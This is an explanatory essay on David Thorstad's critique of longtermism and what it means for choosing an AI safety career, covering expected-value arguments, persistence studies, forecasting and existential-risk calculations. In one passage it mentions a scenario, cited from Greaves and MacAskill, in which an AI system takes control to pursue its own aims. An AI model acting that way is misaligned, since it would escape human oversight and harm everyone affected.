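# David Thorstad's "The Scope of Longtermism" and the case for AI safety careers

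## What longtermists claim, and how it leads to AI safety careers

Longtermism is the view that, in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future, meaning a century or more from now and often much later. Philosophers first developed it for donors who wanted to know where their money would do the most good. It is now one of the main reasons people give for choosing a career in AI safety, the research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

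The size of that class of decisions matters a good deal to someone weighing such a career. In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad (2021) called the question of how large it is the scope question, and answered that the class may be smaller than many longtermists suppose. He was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which published his paper as number 6 in its 2021 working-paper series, right after a leading defence of longtermism (number 5).

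### Expected value and the donor's $10,000

Nobody knows what the next thousand years hold, so longtermists reason with expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. They count future people in the same way. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. That chance alone puts the expected number of future people at 10^14, a hundred trillion, even though on these figures humanity will almost certainly not last that long.

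This kind of judgement is ex ante, meaning that it depends on what the chooser could expect at the time of choosing. An ex post judgement depends on what actually happened. Someone who pays £10 for the £3 ticket and wins has done well ex post but still made a bad purchase ex ante. The ex post version of longtermism is easier to believe, since many acts probably do change the course of history in ways nobody can foresee, but it is little help to someone who has to decide today. Longtermists mostly defend the ex ante version, which is the one Thorstad questions.

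The best-known form of longtermism is axiological strong longtermism (ASL), called "axiological" because it concerns how good options are, not what anyone has a duty to do. In their 2019 working paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill hold that in a wide class of decisions, the best option ex ante is one of the few with the best expected effects on the very long-run future. They start the very long run 100 or even 1,000 years from now, and treat what happens before then as little more than a tie-breaker. Their test case is Shivani, a donor with $10,000 who wants to improve the world as much as she can and will consider any project.

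The argument needs both a vast future and the moral premise that a benefit counts the same whenever it arrives. If future well-being instead lost 1% of its weight each year, everything after the next century would make up only about 37% of the total, even in an infinitely long future with a steady population. Greaves and MacAskill accept that such a discount would defeat the argument, but reply that they know of no moral philosopher who would defend one.

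The two philosophers offer some numbers for Shivani. They suppose that there are 10^15 people to come in expectation, and that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would cut the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percentage points. Her $10,000 would then save 100,000 lives in expectation. If she gave it to the Against Malaria Foundation instead, it would save just under three, based on the estimate they use of about $3,500 per life. Nobody has measured the 0.001 figure, and they grant that it is debatable, but they argue that the gap is so wide that their conclusion would hold even if the figure were far too high.

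### How far the claim reaches

Longtermists do not claim that their view holds for every choice. In her talk *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves says that anyone can construct a counterexample by picking a situation in which no option has predictable effects on the far future. The 2019 paper gives the example of whether to click one's fingers. But she and MacAskill expected ASL to hold well beyond donors like Shivani. They imagine a grantmaker, Sophie, comparing two deworming programmes. One treats more children per dollar. The other works in a country with faster economic growth, where the gain to each child compounds, so it may do more good over time. They concede that this example runs over decades and say only that the same seems likely over millennia, which is a large extrapolation.

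Beckstead (2013) went further in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, arguing that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions of years. According to Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism*, Beckstead suggested that preventing a child's blindness may matter less for the child's sight than for its later effects, such as a faster-growing economy or a different role for the child in the world. Thorstad also discusses Owen Cotton-Barratt, who held that people should make even mundane choices, such as what to talk about over dinner, to promote nearer goals that tend to go along with a good far future.

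In *The case for strong longtermism*, a rewritten version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) narrow the central claim, ASL, to the most important decisions people face today. They name a society or an individual deciding how to spend money on any cause, and an individual choosing a career. So even the narrower version covers career choice. Thorstad still uses the 2019 wording, to avoid ruling out a wider scope by definition.

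### From a vast future to a career in AI safety

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, took up Beckstead's reasoning early. In *How important are future generations?* (2013), it said that a cause's effect on the long-term direction of civilisation is likely to be the most important consideration in judging that cause. By 2021, Greaves and MacAskill had connected this premise to a full chain of steps leading to an AI safety career, with numbers for most of the steps.

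The argument starts from the size of the future. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" gives a main estimate of 10^24 future beings in expectation, a low estimate of 10^18 and a most restricted estimate of 10^14. The two larger figures depend on giving some credence, however small, to people settling space or to conscious digital minds. Someone can accept all these factual claims and still reject longtermism. They matter to a decision only for someone who also thinks that benefits to those distant beings count in full.

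The next step concerns existential risk, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* defines as a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. If 10^14 lives are at stake, then lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. This estimate depends on counting future lives, as longtermists do. A person who cares only about people now alive can agree that extinction would be dreadful, but would count the loss as about eight billion lives rather than a hundred trillion. The estimate also depends on population ethics. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never come to exist are not worse off.

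The claim that AI is a leading source of the risk is also empirical and doesn't depend on longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill report that expert judgement tends to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1% and 10%. In the two scenarios they describe, either the system takes control to pursue its own aims, or an authoritarian government uses it to entrench its rule permanently. In both cases a large population may live on under the new order. This matters to their argument because someone who sees no loss in people never being born can still want whoever does exist to have a good life.

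The case for AI safety careers also relies on the field being neglected, because the next person or dollar tends to achieve more when few people work on a problem. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, at under $30 million a year, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. This step doesn't require longtermism either, but it is the one that can most easily weaken over time. Greaves and MacAskill were not sure their thesis would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

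The two philosophers assume at least a 0.1% chance of AI catastrophe this century, which they call highly conservative, and suppose that $1 billion would avert it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. On these assumptions and the most restricted estimate of the future, each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. They also extend the argument to careers. Adam, a young graduate, can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher, and they think the reasons for Shivani to give money to AI safety are also reasons for Adam to work on it.

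AI safety need not be the best option for the comparison to hold. Greaves and Tarsney reason in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that something else might do even more good than reducing the risks from new technology, but any such alternative would also have to do most of its good in the far future.

The same calculation can be done without longtermism by counting only the eight billion people alive today and supposing that the catastrophe kills all of them. A billion dollars then saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, about three times the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill give for malaria nets. But raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, lowers the cost to $250 per life. So whether the career argument needs longtermism depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the work reduces that likelihood.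 The second is harder to estimate. In *antimonyanthony's shortform*, the Effective Altruism Forum contributor antimonyanthony objects to colleagues who want to drop longtermism from the pitch, on the grounds that a high risk of extinction within our lifetimes is not enough. Arguments that people can reduce that risk cheaply enough to beat work on global health or animal welfare, antimonyanthony writes, seem to be missing.

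### Longtermist options and swamping options

Thorstad splits the value of an option *o* into a short-term part S and a long-term part L to state exactly what he is challenging. He measures changes in each, ΔS and ΔL, against a baseline such as doing nothing, and writes E[ ] for expected value.

A longtermist option is one whose expected long-term effects are near-best among everything available:

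E[ΔL_o] ≥ T × (the largest E[ΔL] of any option)

T is the threshold for "near-best", and he suggests 0.9. A swamping option is one whose expected long-term benefit is larger than the expected short-term effect, good or bad, of any option:

E[ΔL_o] > (the largest |E[ΔS]| of any option)

An option can pass one test and fail the other. In Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper, Shivani also considers a $10,000 grant towards better institutions for a future world government, which they value at 100 lives, compared with 100,000 for the AI grant. If we leave aside the long-term effects of malaria nets, the world-government grant is a swamping option, since 100 is far more than three. But it falls far short of the 90,000 lives required for a longtermist option. The AI grant passes both tests. When the best option ex ante passes both, Thorstad says that swamping ASL is true of the decision.

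ASL can also be true without swamping. What is best for the next few decades may often be close to best for the far future as well, as some people believe of economic growth. The best option would then count as longtermist even if its long-term effects were modest. Thorstad leaves such cases aside. He says the leading arguments for ASL rely on swamping, and that swamping makes the view revisionary because it implies that the options people took to be best for short-term reasons are often not best. Swamping also supports the move from value to duty. Longtermists argue that the stakes are high enough to override a person's other obligations and prerogatives, and that argument is weaker if the long-term stakes are smaller. Leaving these cases aside matters little for Adam, because if development economics and AI safety did about equally well by both short-term and long-term standards, longtermism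 would give him no reason to switch.

### The asteroid survey

Thorstad thinks swamping ASL may have been true of some decisions, such as the United States Congress's decision in the 1990s to fund the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects to track asteroids and other objects that might hit the Earth. For $70 million, the survey mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth about once every 600,000 years. Suppose that the survey can predict impacts only over the next hundred years, that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that 10^13 people are still to come, the bottom of the range he cites. Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, compared with several thousand dollars for the best charities that aim at short-term benefits.

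The $7 does not follow from those inputs. His own note describes multiplying the number of future lives by the chance of an impact in a given century and by the chance that the impact causes extinction:

10^13 × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,667 lives

Dividing $70 million by 1,667 gives about $42,000 per life. One gets $7 only by leaving out the factor of 1/6,000. The $7 figure appears in both the 2021 working paper and the manuscript that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted.

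With the factor restored, the survey is less cost-effective than the best short-term charities at the low end of his range. At 10^14 future lives it costs about $4,200 per life, which is roughly equal to those charities, and at 10^15 it costs $420, which is far better. These figures assume that a warning would save us. Thorstad also considers the case where people have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preparing for the impact and surviving it, which multiplies every cost by a thousand. The survey then needs about 10^17 future lives to match the charities. Greaves and MacAskill would call that figure conservative, since it is below their low estimate of 10^18. They also make their own estimate for asteroid detection, using different inputs.

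The error doesn't weaken Thorstad's thesis. He grants the longtermist's valuation only for the sake of argument, and notes that some readers will reject it because they see no value in adding future people, or because they fear that research on detecting asteroids will lead to dangerous technology for deflecting them. On his most cautious figures, once corrected, Congress could have saved more lives by spending the $70 million on malaria nets, so he concedes more to longtermists than he meant to.

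## The 2021 arguments that large, predictable long-term effects are rare

In the first version of his paper, Thorstad based his case on what he called the rarity thesis, the claim that very few of the options people face are swamping longtermist options. These are options whose expected long-term benefits outweigh anything at stake in the short term. He argued that acts seldom have large, lasting effects, and that when they might, people can seldom tell whether the effects would be good or bad. He drew two challenges to longtermism from this thesis, one about choices within a single cause and one about options that people don't know they have.

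Later versions drop the name and refer instead to three "scope-limiting factors", but keep most of the reasoning. The revised working paper says that "many" options lack large long-term effects, while the text for the journal makes the stronger claim that "most" do.

### Rapid diminution

A very large effect on the far future is less likely than a small one, and how much it adds to expected value depends on how much less likely it is. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper that the institute published, describes a race between shrinking probabilities and growing impact. Under rapid diminution, the probabilities shrink faster than the impact grows, so large effects add little expected value.

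Thorstad illustrates this with a normal curve. Suppose an option's long-term effect is as likely to be bad as good, with a standard deviation worth ten lives. The probability of a benefit worth more than fifty lives is then below one in a million. Effects worth billions of lives are possible in principle, but they are too improbable to make a real difference to the expected value.

The thin tail in this example comes from assuming a normal curve, and in the journal version he adds that a normal curve is not always the right model of far-future effects. To see the effect of a fatter tail, suppose an option will save at least one life, and the probability of saving at least N lives is 1/N, up to a limit of 10^14. An effect ten times as large is then ten times less likely, and the expected benefit is only about 33 lives. If the probability is instead 1/√N, an effect has to be a hundred times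 as large to be ten times less likely. The chance of reaching the limit is still only one in ten million, but the expected benefit rises to about 20 million lives.

Longtermists are in effect claiming that some options have fat tails. On the figures Greaves and MacAskill used in 2019, Shivani's $10,000 for AI safety had a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10^15 lives. A normal curve with a standard deviation of ten lives rules out such a chance, so using the curve to argue against the longtermists' claim assumes the conclusion. The argument needs evidence about how often acts have large, lasting effects.

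### Bombed cities, ploughs and the slave trade

Thorstad draws that evidence from persistence studies, which trace the effects of historical events into later periods. He points to the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, which one might expect to have left the worst-hit places permanently poorer and less populated.

Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, studied 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed half of all buildings in the median target. Davis and Weinstein tested whether a big enough shock can push a city onto a permanently lower path, in which case the worst-hit cities should have stayed small, or whether each city tends to return to one size and should therefore regain what it lost. They used data on deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the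 part of each city's wartime population change that came from the bombing, then compared it with growth from 1947 to 1965. A coefficient of −1 would mean full recovery, and they found −1.03.

Manufacturing recovered as well. Davis and Weinstein found that, among the ten cities that had lost the most buildings per person, the median city lost nearly 25% of its share of Japanese manufacturing between 1938 and 1948. Over the next two decades, the median change was a gain of 40%. Cities typically regained even the particular industries they had before the war. The result fits their earlier work on city populations, *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, which also found that city size recovers in the long run from large temporary shocks.

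Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 districts, a tenth of which took about 70% of the bombs and other ordnance. Simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts could mislead, because military planners did not pick targets at random. For example, they largely spared the poor north-west because it was close to China. Miguel and Roland therefore based their estimate on each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, where bombing was heaviest. Cold War negotiators had fixed that line in 1954, and its exact position had little to do with local conditions. They estimated that going from no bombing to the average amount raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. The national poverty rate was 41%, so any lasting effect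 on the average district was small.

These studies support a narrower claim than the one Thorstad makes. He writes that the differences had disappeared "a half-century later", but the Japanese data end in 1965 and 1969 and the Vietnamese data in 2002. They therefore cover only 20 to 30 years, far short of the timescales that concern longtermists. Effects that vanish within 30 years still support his argument, since they will hardly matter in a thousand years, but the studies can't show what happens to the effects that last longer.

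They also compare places within one country, so they would miss any harm the war did to the country as a whole. Miguel and Roland acknowledge this, and note that income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia, though these countries differ in many other ways. They also found signs of higher disability rates in heavily bombed provinces, and high poverty in Quang Tri, the province that suffered most. Extra state investment seems to have helped the bombed regions recover. In the working paper that preceded the article, Miguel and Roland (2006) concluded only that local recovery "can be rapid under certain conditions".

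Those conditions don't always hold. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) describes how the legacy of war has held back growth and structural change in neighbouring Laos, which is still among the poorest countries in the world. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) found that Hiroshima's layout recovered within five years of the atomic bomb, but their model also has a possible outcome in which the city centre does not recover.

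A more basic objection is that a city can return to its earlier population with different people. More than 100,000 people died in the two atomic bombings, and we can't infer what they or their descendants would have done from the fact that Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war size by the mid-1950s. Population figures also don't measure changes in how governments think about nuclear war. Thorstad accepts part of this objection in a note to the journal version. He does not claim that the bombings had no significant long-term effects, since they ended a major war, but only that many of the demographic and economic effects did not last. This is a large concession, because ending a war is the kind of change through which an act might matter centuries later, and we can't learn from city statistics how often that happens.

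Some effects do seem to have lasted for centuries. Researchers have argued that the plough led to a sharper division of labour between men and women, that the African slave trade left the hardest-hit regions poorer and less trusting, and that the Catholic Church spread personality traits now common in Western, educated, industrialised societies. Thorstad responds that other researchers dispute many of these findings and have offered different explanations. He adds that there are few such findings, which fits the claim that such effects are rare, and that most of the events had short-term effects of comparable importance. The slave trade, for example, killed and enslaved millions of people, and the plough made farms far more productive.

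The point about short-term effects matters most for his thesis, because long-term effects that only match the short-term ones don't swamp them. But the evidence may be skewed towards big events. Economists study the plough and the slave trade because both were enormous at the time. If a minor decision in the year 1200 had equally large consequences today, nobody would know to look for it. Thorstad mentions a related worry, that the field's methods may prevent economists from examining every kind of lasting effect. Persistence studies give some reason to expect most effects to fade, but they can't measure how unlikely very large lasting effects are.

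### Washing out

Thorstad accepts that some effects last. The Roman sack of Carthage helped to establish an empire that shaped Western civilisation, and Thorstad said in a talk on the paper that people at the time could have expected it to be momentous. But it is hard to say even now whether the sack made the world better or worse, and a Roman general had far less evidence. When the possible benefits and harms largely cancel in this way, the expected value is said to wash out.

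One argument for cancellation is that someone who knows nothing about an option's long-term value has no reason to think it good rather than bad. Thorstad says they should therefore begin with a prior (a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence) that is symmetric about zero. Evidence about the far future is usually weak, so it shouldn't move them far from that prior. The updated distribution doesn't have to be perfectly symmetric, since much of the possible good and bad still cancels out if it is slightly lopsided.

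But when the stakes are large enough, a slight imbalance between an act's possible good and bad effects can matter a great deal. Suppose that an act has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^14 lives, and that its chance of causing the same number of deaths is 1% smaller. Then 99% of the expected benefit cancels, but the act still saves 1,000 lives in expectation. So washing out does little to limit longtermism unless very large effects are also very unlikely. Thorstad says that neither argument is enough without the other.

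The other argument for washing out is pessimism about forecasting. Thorstad had a research assistant look for good studies of long-term predictions. The assistant found a couple of dozen records of mixed quality for forecasts over 20 or 30 years, and nothing credible over a century or more outside a few sciences such as astronomy. The journal version adds a manuscript by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues to the track records, but Thorstad still knows of no study that tests forecasts over centuries in ordinary human affairs.

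Most economists and risk analysts are also unwilling to forecast several centuries ahead, and those who have to plan for very long-term risks increasingly use methods that list the dangers without estimating how likely they are. Thorstad takes this reluctance as some evidence that such forecasts can't be made well. He grants that it might instead reflect the caution of the social sciences, where researchers may hold views they wouldn't publish.

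He adds that value is harder to predict than any single quantity. A charity can estimate how many malaria deaths its bed nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population size, economic growth and government health spending. The value of the future depends on all of these together.

None of this shows that forecasts over centuries would fail. Hardly anyone has made such forecasts and checked the results, so there is no record of failure either. But without a record, it is hard to know how much to trust a forecast, and the level of trust makes an enormous difference.

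### How much of a forecast to believe

The journal version includes a formula for this, which Thorstad takes from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. The earlier working paper only mentions their model. It assumes that the chooser starts with a normal prior centred on zero, with a spread (standard deviation) of σ_U, and then receives a forecast *s* that contains random error with a spread of σ_ε. The best estimate of the option's value is D × *s*, where

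D = 1 / (1 + σ_ε² / σ_U²)

If the forecast contains no error, D is 1 and the chooser should believe it fully. As the error grows, D falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the prior.

Suppose the prior has a spread of 10 lives, the error has a spread of 100, and a forecaster predicts that a project will save 1,000 lives. Then D = 1/(1 + 10,000/100) = 1/101, and the estimate falls from 1,000 lives to about 9.9.

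The result depends heavily on the spread and shape of the prior, though. With the same forecast and error but a spread of 1,000 lives instead of 10, D is about 0.99 and the estimate is 990 lives. So the formula shrinks a large forecast to almost nothing only if the chooser already thought large effects very unlikely, or if the error is enormous. With a fat-tailed prior whose density falls with the cube of the effect's size, the forecast of 1,000 lives shrinks only to about 970, because the chooser thinks a real effect of that size is more likely than an error ten times the usual size. The argument therefore depends again on rapid diminution. A longtermist who thinks that some acts have fat-tailed effects can accept the general method and still believe much of a large forecast, provided that the forecaster's errors are not much larger still.

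### Washing out and cluelessness

In 2016, Hilary Greaves described a different problem, called complex cluelessness. It arises when there are strong reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and no evident way to weigh them against each other. The expected value of those effects then has no definite sign, whereas effects that wash out have an expected value close to zero, which lets the chooser go by the short term.

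According to Thorstad, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen concluded in 2021 that a longtermist may have no clear reason to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. For example, suppose that a donation for malaria nets saves three lives now. One reasonable reading of the evidence is that it will save another 1,000 in the long run, and an equally reasonable one is that it will lead to 1,000 deaths. The overall effect is then either 1,003 lives saved or 997 lost, and knowing about the first three doesn't help us tell which.

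Thorstad's argument doesn't rest on cluelessness. Greaves warned against exaggerating how clueless people are in everyday decisions, and Thorstad thinks she was right because the expected short-term effects of most such decisions far outweigh the long-term ones. But he concedes in a note that full symmetry may be the wrong assumption in cases of complex cluelessness.

The concession doesn't help the longtermist much. An option whose long-term effects have no definite sign doesn't clearly have a larger expected benefit than everything else, so swamping ASL would not clearly be true of the decision. But the concession does weaken Thorstad's comforting claim that people can safely ignore the far future in most of what they do.

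### Options nobody has thought of

Even if swamping longtermist options are rare, a person needs only one, and whether they have one depends partly on what counts as an option. Thorstad gives the example of a person fleeing masked attackers down an alley, who can turn left, turn right, or stop and fight. The person could also break a weak pipe they are passing, which would spray the attackers with hot steam. They could work this out from what they see and know of physics, but they haven't thought of it. Many decision theorists would say that the person does nothing wrong by running, because an ex ante judgement should allow for options a person has failed to notice as well as facts they don't know.

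The counting argument builds on this. If people choose only among options they are aware of, they usually have five or ten, perhaps a couple of dozen. Suppose one option in a thousand is a swamping longtermist option and people's options are a random sample. Someone with ten options then has about a 1% chance of having one, while someone with a million almost certainly does. But if one option in ten qualifies, someone with ten options has a 65% chance. Thorstad acknowledges that the inference depends on how large a majority the rarity thesis supports, and he doesn't put a number on it.

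Thorstad applies the argument to a donor with $5,000 to spend on childhood blindness. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children on particular days would greatly improve the course of history. If every physically possible use of the money counts as an option, treating those children is one of them, and swamping ASL may well be true of the decision. But a real donor chooses between half a dozen well-known charities, and it is much less likely that any of those is a swamping option.

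The weak point is the assumption of a random sample, because donors' options often come from a search. If researchers have been looking for projects with large long-term effects, even a short list may contain one. Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for more such research when good options are lacking. Thorstad replies that this makes sense for extinction risks, which could absorb trillions of dollars, but not for deworming. Ending worm infections entirely would cost billions, so surveying millions of regions to find the perfect place to start could cost more than it was worth. In the journal version he adds that he is concerned with deep unawareness, since a few hours of reading can fix shallow unawareness.

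### Choices within one cause

The first version also includes what Thorstad calls the area challenge, which is that swamping ASL often fails when people choose between projects within one cause. In his talk, Thorstad returns to Greaves and MacAskill's two deworming programmes. Nobody has a track record of predicting how a health programme will affect the world over centuries. A longtermist might say that treating children in a future centre of technology would bring space travel forward, but the programme might also be in the wrong region, or save someone who goes on to do great harm. Even GiveWell, a charity evaluator that he describes as sympathetic to longtermism, writes hundreds of pages on the effects of such programmes without trying to predict them over centuries.

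In the revised working paper, Thorstad replaces the deworming example with a similar argument about childhood blindness. A child who keeps their sight might grow up to help found a world government or to oppose one, and Thorstad points out that we don't know which would be better, since a world government founded too early might become a tyranny.

The challenge is most convincing where a project could affect the future in many small ways, with no reason to expect any of them to dominate. It is weaker where most of the long-term value comes through a single path that people can study. Thorstad thought asteroid detection was such a case, because nearly all of its long-term value comes from lowering the chance of extinction.

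## From an exception for philanthropists to a challenge to AI safety work

Asteroid detection was one example of a wider exception that Thorstad made in 2021. He held that swamping ASL was probably true for a cause-neutral philanthropist, a donor free to give to any cause. In a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, he said that "absolutely nothing I've said in this paper should touch the argument" for longtermism in that case. He thought the same of "adjacent decisions", such as whether to become a global priorities researcher, who studies which of the world's problems most deserve attention.

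Thorstad didn't mention AI safety careers. But a graduate who considers every cause and then picks AI safety makes much the same kind of choice as the donor, so in 2021 his arguments gave that graduate little reason to reconsider. They gave more reason as he revised the paper.

### The test for an exception

In the talk, Thorstad also offered a way to find other exceptions. He looked for options whose expected long-term benefit is about ten times larger than anything at stake in the short term, and suggested three conditions that would usually be enough for an option to qualify. Most of the option's long-term effect should come through a single causal path. That path should have a real chance, say one in 100 million, of doing at least as much good as saving 8 billion lives. The chance of it doing equally great harm should be much smaller.

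One in 100 million times 8 billion is 80 lives, well over ten times the roughly three lives that Shivani, the donor with $10,000, could save with malaria nets.

AI safety research plausibly meets the condition about a single path, since most of its long-term value comes from lowering the chance of a catastrophe. The condition about harm is harder to meet. A technique that makes an AI system easier to control may also make it more useful, and so speed up the development of more dangerous systems, whereas tracking an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit the Earth. Thorstad left his listeners to apply the test to their own favourite causes. When he later wrote about AI, one of his main objections was that safety work may cause this kind of harm.

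### Two revisions

The revised working paper still has June 2021 on its cover, but Thorstad cites work from 2022 in it. Harris had described the three scope-limiting factors by December 2023, so the revision probably dates from 2022 or 2023. Thorstad now uses a single past decision, Congress's funding of the asteroid survey, as the good case instead of the cause-neutral philanthropist. He uses childhood blindness as the bad case.

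Thorstad adds that a child whose sight a charity saves may grow up to run a large corporation, but the region might have developed in much the same way with someone else in charge of the corporation. Likewise, a researcher's contribution is the difference between their work and the work of whoever would otherwise have had the job.

The journal version came later still. Thorstad probably finished it between November 2023 and 2025, since he cites news reports from November 2023 and lists as forthcoming a collection, *Essays on Longtermism*, that Oxford University Press published in 2025. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, lists the paper as forthcoming.

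In this version, existential risk, including risk from AI, replaces childhood blindness as the bad case. Thorstad is also more sceptical overall. In the introduction, he now writes that the scope of longtermism "is far narrower" than many longtermists suppose, rather than "may be narrower". He also weakens his claim that swamping ASL "may well have been true" of the asteroid survey to "may perhaps have been true". He doesn't explain why he dropped the exception for philanthropists, or say that it was a mistake.

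### The three factors applied to AI

Thorstad gives two reasons to expect rapid diminution to apply to work on existential risk. One is a dilemma. If existential risk is high, preventing one catastrophe gains little, because another is likely to follow. If risk is low, a looming catastrophe is hard to find and prevent.

The low-risk half of this dilemma is weak, because asteroid detection, which Thorstad himself accepts as a good case for longtermism, is a counterexample. The risk from asteroids is tiny, yet astronomers found most of the large ones at a modest cost. The high-risk half, which depends on a calculation from his earlier work, is much stronger.

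His other reason is that AI is a large, well-funded industry that even rich donors struggle to shift or slow down. He says that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry more careful. Many longtermists came to feel that the company was not a strong advocate for safety. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and the longtermists lost their seats on the board.

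This is a single case, and it concerns an attempt to steer a company rather than to do research. It also doesn't fit rapid diminution very well, because directors who remove the head of a leading AI company, even briefly, have a large effect on the industry. The episode casts doubt on whether that effect was good, which is a question about washing out.

Thorstad uses it for that purpose as well. The money may have helped to build a company that will develop dangerous systems, and the boardroom fight may have cost longtermists influence in the technology industry. He also suggests that longtermist lobbying for limits on exports of computer chips to China may have worsened relations between the two most powerful countries. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, the hosts, Pierson and Gibert, asked him which efforts had done harm. He added that lobbying over extinction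 had provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, including rules on fraud and deepfake pornography. Pierson wasn't convinced, and pointed to the many grants and academic jobs for work on AI's other harms.

An attempt can turn out badly and still have been a good bet when it was made. But these cases show that harm is a real possibility, and the next donor or graduate has to allow for it in their estimate. Thorstad thinks they also have much less evidence to go on than NASA did. Astronomers have records of past impacts and good models of the damage, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or has a track record of predicting one.

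Thorstad is least convincing when he applies the last factor, option unawareness. Many longtermists think they already know of excellent options, such as funding AI safety research. He replies that critics dispute both the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the work. They do, but disputing an option's value doesn't show that people are unaware of it. The person in the alley had never thought of breaking the steam pipe, whereas a graduate considering AI safety knows the option exists and is unsure how good it is. Doubts about its value belong with the other two factors, and counting them again here makes his case look stronger than it is.

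Thorstad gives another reason why it matters how much better the work is than its alternatives. Greaves and Tarsney discuss an argument that the stakes of existential risk are so high that they should govern even trivial choices, such as whether to buy a cheaper breakfast cereal and donate the savings. Thorstad thinks this conclusion might follow if work on existential risk were ten or twenty orders of magnitude better than anything else, but not if it were only a few orders better.

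Thorstad says that he has not attempted a "conclusive refutation" of the case for work on existential risk, and that swamping ASL could be true of a decision even when all three factors are present. He concludes that the burden of proof now falls on longtermists, who have to show in each case that the factors are absent or that the option is good enough to overcome them. This gives someone choosing a career a reason to ask for a better argument for AI safety work, but it is not an argument against that work.

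### Why high risk can make safety work less valuable

The calculation behind the high-risk half of the dilemma comes from Thorstad's "High Risk, Low Reward" (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2023). The result is surprising because people usually assume that reducing the danger to humanity is worth more when the danger is greater.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and that each century humanity gets through is worth 1. The chance of getting through *n* centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

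(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

Now suppose that someone removes all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. Each term loses one factor of (1 − r), and the total becomes

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

The gain is 1/r − (1 − r)/r = 1, or one century's value, whatever *r* is. With a risk of 20% per century, the value of the future rises from 4 centuries to 5. With a risk of 0.01%, it rises from 9,999 to 10,000.

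Thorstad explained the idea to Pierson and Gibert with a medical example. At 34 he would accept a gruelling treatment with a 50% chance of working, because he would have a long life ahead of him if it did. At 95 he might prefer a comfortable last few years, since something else would probably kill him soon anyway.

The effect on the case for AI safety is large. Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 figures put the cost of saving a life at ten cents, assuming that $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points and that 10^15 future people are at stake. If the risk is instead 20% in every century, and ten billion people live in each, surviving this century is worth only five centuries, or 50 billion lives. The same $1 billion then saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. This is still about twice as good as malaria nets, which save a life for $4,000, but the advantage has fallen from 40,000-fold.

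A longtermist can avoid this result by arguing that the risk won't stay high. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is in unusual danger now but will be very safe if it survives this period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries, and removing the 20% risk is worth 2,000 of them. On the same assumptions as before, spending $1 billion saves lives at $1 each.

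The gain depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risk stays at 20% for three centuries before falling, removing this century's risk is worth about 1,280 centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the gain drops to about 270 centuries, and if it lasts twenty, to about 30. Thorstad therefore says that risk has to fall by four or five orders of magnitude fairly soon and then stay low for a very long time. He finds this hard to believe, partly because longtermists often blame today's high risk on powerful technology, which will presumably become more powerful.

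But a longtermist doesn't have to be confident in the hypothesis. Someone who gives it a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk, should still value removing this century's risk at about 200 centuries. The figure falls to one or two centuries only if they give the hypothesis a chance of about one in 2,000 or less. Thorstad recognizes that the two sides differ over how likely the hypothesis is. He told Pierson and Gibert that "all of the disagreement is about priors", since both sides agree that there is little evidence either way.

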